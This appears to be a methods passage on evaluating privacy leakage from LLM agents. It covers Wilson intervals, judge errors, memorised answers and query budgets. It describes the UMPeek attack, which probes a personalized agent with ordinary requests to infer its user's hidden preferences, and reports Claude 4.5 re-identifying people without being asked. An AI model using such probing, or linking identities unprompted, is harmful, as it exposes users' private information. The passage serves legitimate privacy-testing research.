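A correct statement about a secret doesn't show where the agent got it. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) develops rules for deciding when an agent's behaviour supports a claim about hidden information. Here too, the agent is the source of the leak. The paper's attack, UMPeek, sends ordinary requests to an agent that remembers its user's preferences and tries to infer those preferences from the agent's behaviour.

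Suppose an outsider asks the agent to recommend a restaurant and doesn't mention diet. If the agent suggests only vegetarian places, UMPeek hypothesizes that the agent remembers a vegetarian diet. It repeats the request to see whether the pattern continues, then asks for something different, such as catering. Another vegetarian choice supports the hypothesis, and a menu centred on meat counts against it. If the outsider had asked for vegetarian food, UMPeek would ignore the choice, because the request would already explain it.

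In the evaluation, a claim about the user earned credit only if it matched the hidden information and was tied to a visible choice.

The same reasoning applies to a staffing agent that sends Dev's plan to a director after a slow lookup. If the user asked for a director's approval, sending the plan isn't evidence that the agent used the lookup time. If the agent also sends the plan after a fast lookup, the delay probably isn't the reason. The evidence that the agent used the delay is much stronger if its decision changes with the delay while everything else stays the same.

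GIF, Štorek and colleagues' method for estimating how much each part of a prompt influences the output, could help a tester choose which signals to vary. It normally needs access to the model's internal calculations, which commercial services rarely provide, but the researchers found that much smaller models could often identify the influential parts for a larger one. However, GIF measures the effect of very small changes to one prompt, so it doesn't replace running the agent with the signal removed.

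### How much 20 trials can show

In InferLink, Claude 4.5 found the right person in 16 of 20 ordinary analyses based on personal habits. The observed rate is 80%, but another 20 cases might have given a different result. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. For a success rate *p* in *n* trials, its limits are

( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* ),

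where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.8 and *n* = 20, the formula gives (0.896 ± 0.200) / 1.192, or about 58% to 92%.

Even the lower limit is far above chance. Each table had ten people, so an agent picking one person from each at random would have a 1 in 100 chance of finding the matching pair. The result is good evidence that Claude 4.5 linked people without being asked, but only a rough estimate of how often it did so.

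Small differences between such results mean little. Claude 4.5 found 14 of 20 matches for clues about times and places, and the interval for that result, about 48% to 85%, overlaps heavily with the first. Across all three kinds of clue, it found 46 of 60, which narrows the interval to about 65% to 86%.

The formula assumes the trials are independent. Repeating the same task adds less information than testing new tasks, because the results are likely to be similar. The pricing study ran three trials for each of 60 firms, so Li and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling whole firms. AgentTell's 7,630 loaded sessions came from only 100 tasks, so treating every session as independent would make the results look more precise than they are.

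### Memorised answers and lucky guesses

An agent may already know the answer from its training data, especially if the test uses a famous dataset such as the Netflix ratings or AOL searches, which people have discussed online for years. It might also find the answer in the test's own files. In both cases, it would still succeed after the tester removed the signal, so comparing results with and without the signal would reveal the problem.

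Invented secrets reduce this risk if the agent can't read the answer key. *VEX-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents assess software vulnerabilities, keeps its answers outside the isolated environment where the agent works. Security experts wrote the answers, so the agent can search the web for background information without finding the answers. The researchers also looked for signs that the models had memorised the source material and found no meaningful evidence.

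Test cases with nothing to find show how often an observer draws a conclusion without evidence. Without them, lucky guesses are hard to spot. In the mental health test by Das and colleagues, the observer wrongly diagnosed every patient who had no condition. Discussion of common conditions such as depression and anxiety seems to have led it to guess them. If all the patients had been ill, some of those guesses would have been right and looked like successful inferences.

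Counting failed sessions as sessions without a leak makes an agent that often crashes or misunderstands the task appear to protect privacy. AgentTell counted them this way, and about 8% of its loaded sessions ended with a wrong option or no recorded choice. Reporting failures separately avoids this problem. Reporting refusals separately also helps, because an agent that refuses to answer may still know the secret.

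### Judge errors

Many studies use a language model to judge whether a conversation revealed a secret. Das and colleagues compared their judge with human reviewers on two sets of 20 conversations about family medical history. The judge found 13 of the 14 leaks in one set and 15 of the 16 in the other, with no false alarms. It missed the other two leaks because the conversations also mentioned hypothetical conditions, and it required more evidence about which condition was real.

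These are good results, but other judges might reach different verdicts. The judge scored each conversation from 1 to 10, and a score of 9 or higher counted as a leak. When the researchers compared three models as judges, the scores matched exactly in as few as 68% of cases. Even when they allowed a difference of three points, which can easily change whether a conversation counts as a leak, agreement reached only 87.8%.

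A study with a fixed list of possible answers can avoid this problem. AgentTell's access log records which option the agent chose, and a program can check whether a guessed salary band matches the true one. If a study needs a judge to interpret free text, people can review a sample of both positive and negative verdicts to see how often the judge is wrong in each direction.

### Too few queries

A test that stops early can make a signal look safe. In the pricing study, most of the disguises seemed to work after one question but not after 16. Das and colleagues saw a similar effect in conversations. With their two multi-turn methods, the observer learned the family medical history of 65% and 75% of patients, compared with 15% for an earlier method that treated each message as a new attempt.

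In a related test about confidential meetings, an observer that planned several steps ahead was most likely to succeed after 10 to 20 exchanges. A test limited to five exchanges would have missed much of the risk. If a plot of success against the number of queries is still rising at the end, the test stopped too soon. A flat curve is less conclusive, since the observer may have run out of good questions.

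### A weak agent taken as proof of safety

An agent may fail to infer a secret because of its own limits. Das and colleagues repeated the family history test with observers based on models of three sizes, measured in parameters.

| Size of the observer's model | Patients whose family history leaked | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 11 of 20 (55%) | 34% to 74% |
| 32 billion parameters | 13 of 20 (65%) | 43% to 82% |
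| 70 billion parameters | 18 of 20 (90%) | 70% to 97% |

The samples are too small to measure the effect of model size precisely, and the models came from different families. But the agent holding the records was the same each time, so a defender who tested it only with the smallest model would probably have underestimated the risk.

Comparing the agent's success rate with the estimated leakage can reveal this error. In the earlier response-time example, an ideal observer could name the band 10.6% of the time after one lookup, compared with 6.3% without the signal. If an agent stays at 6.3%, it isn't using the lookup time, but a more capable agent still could.
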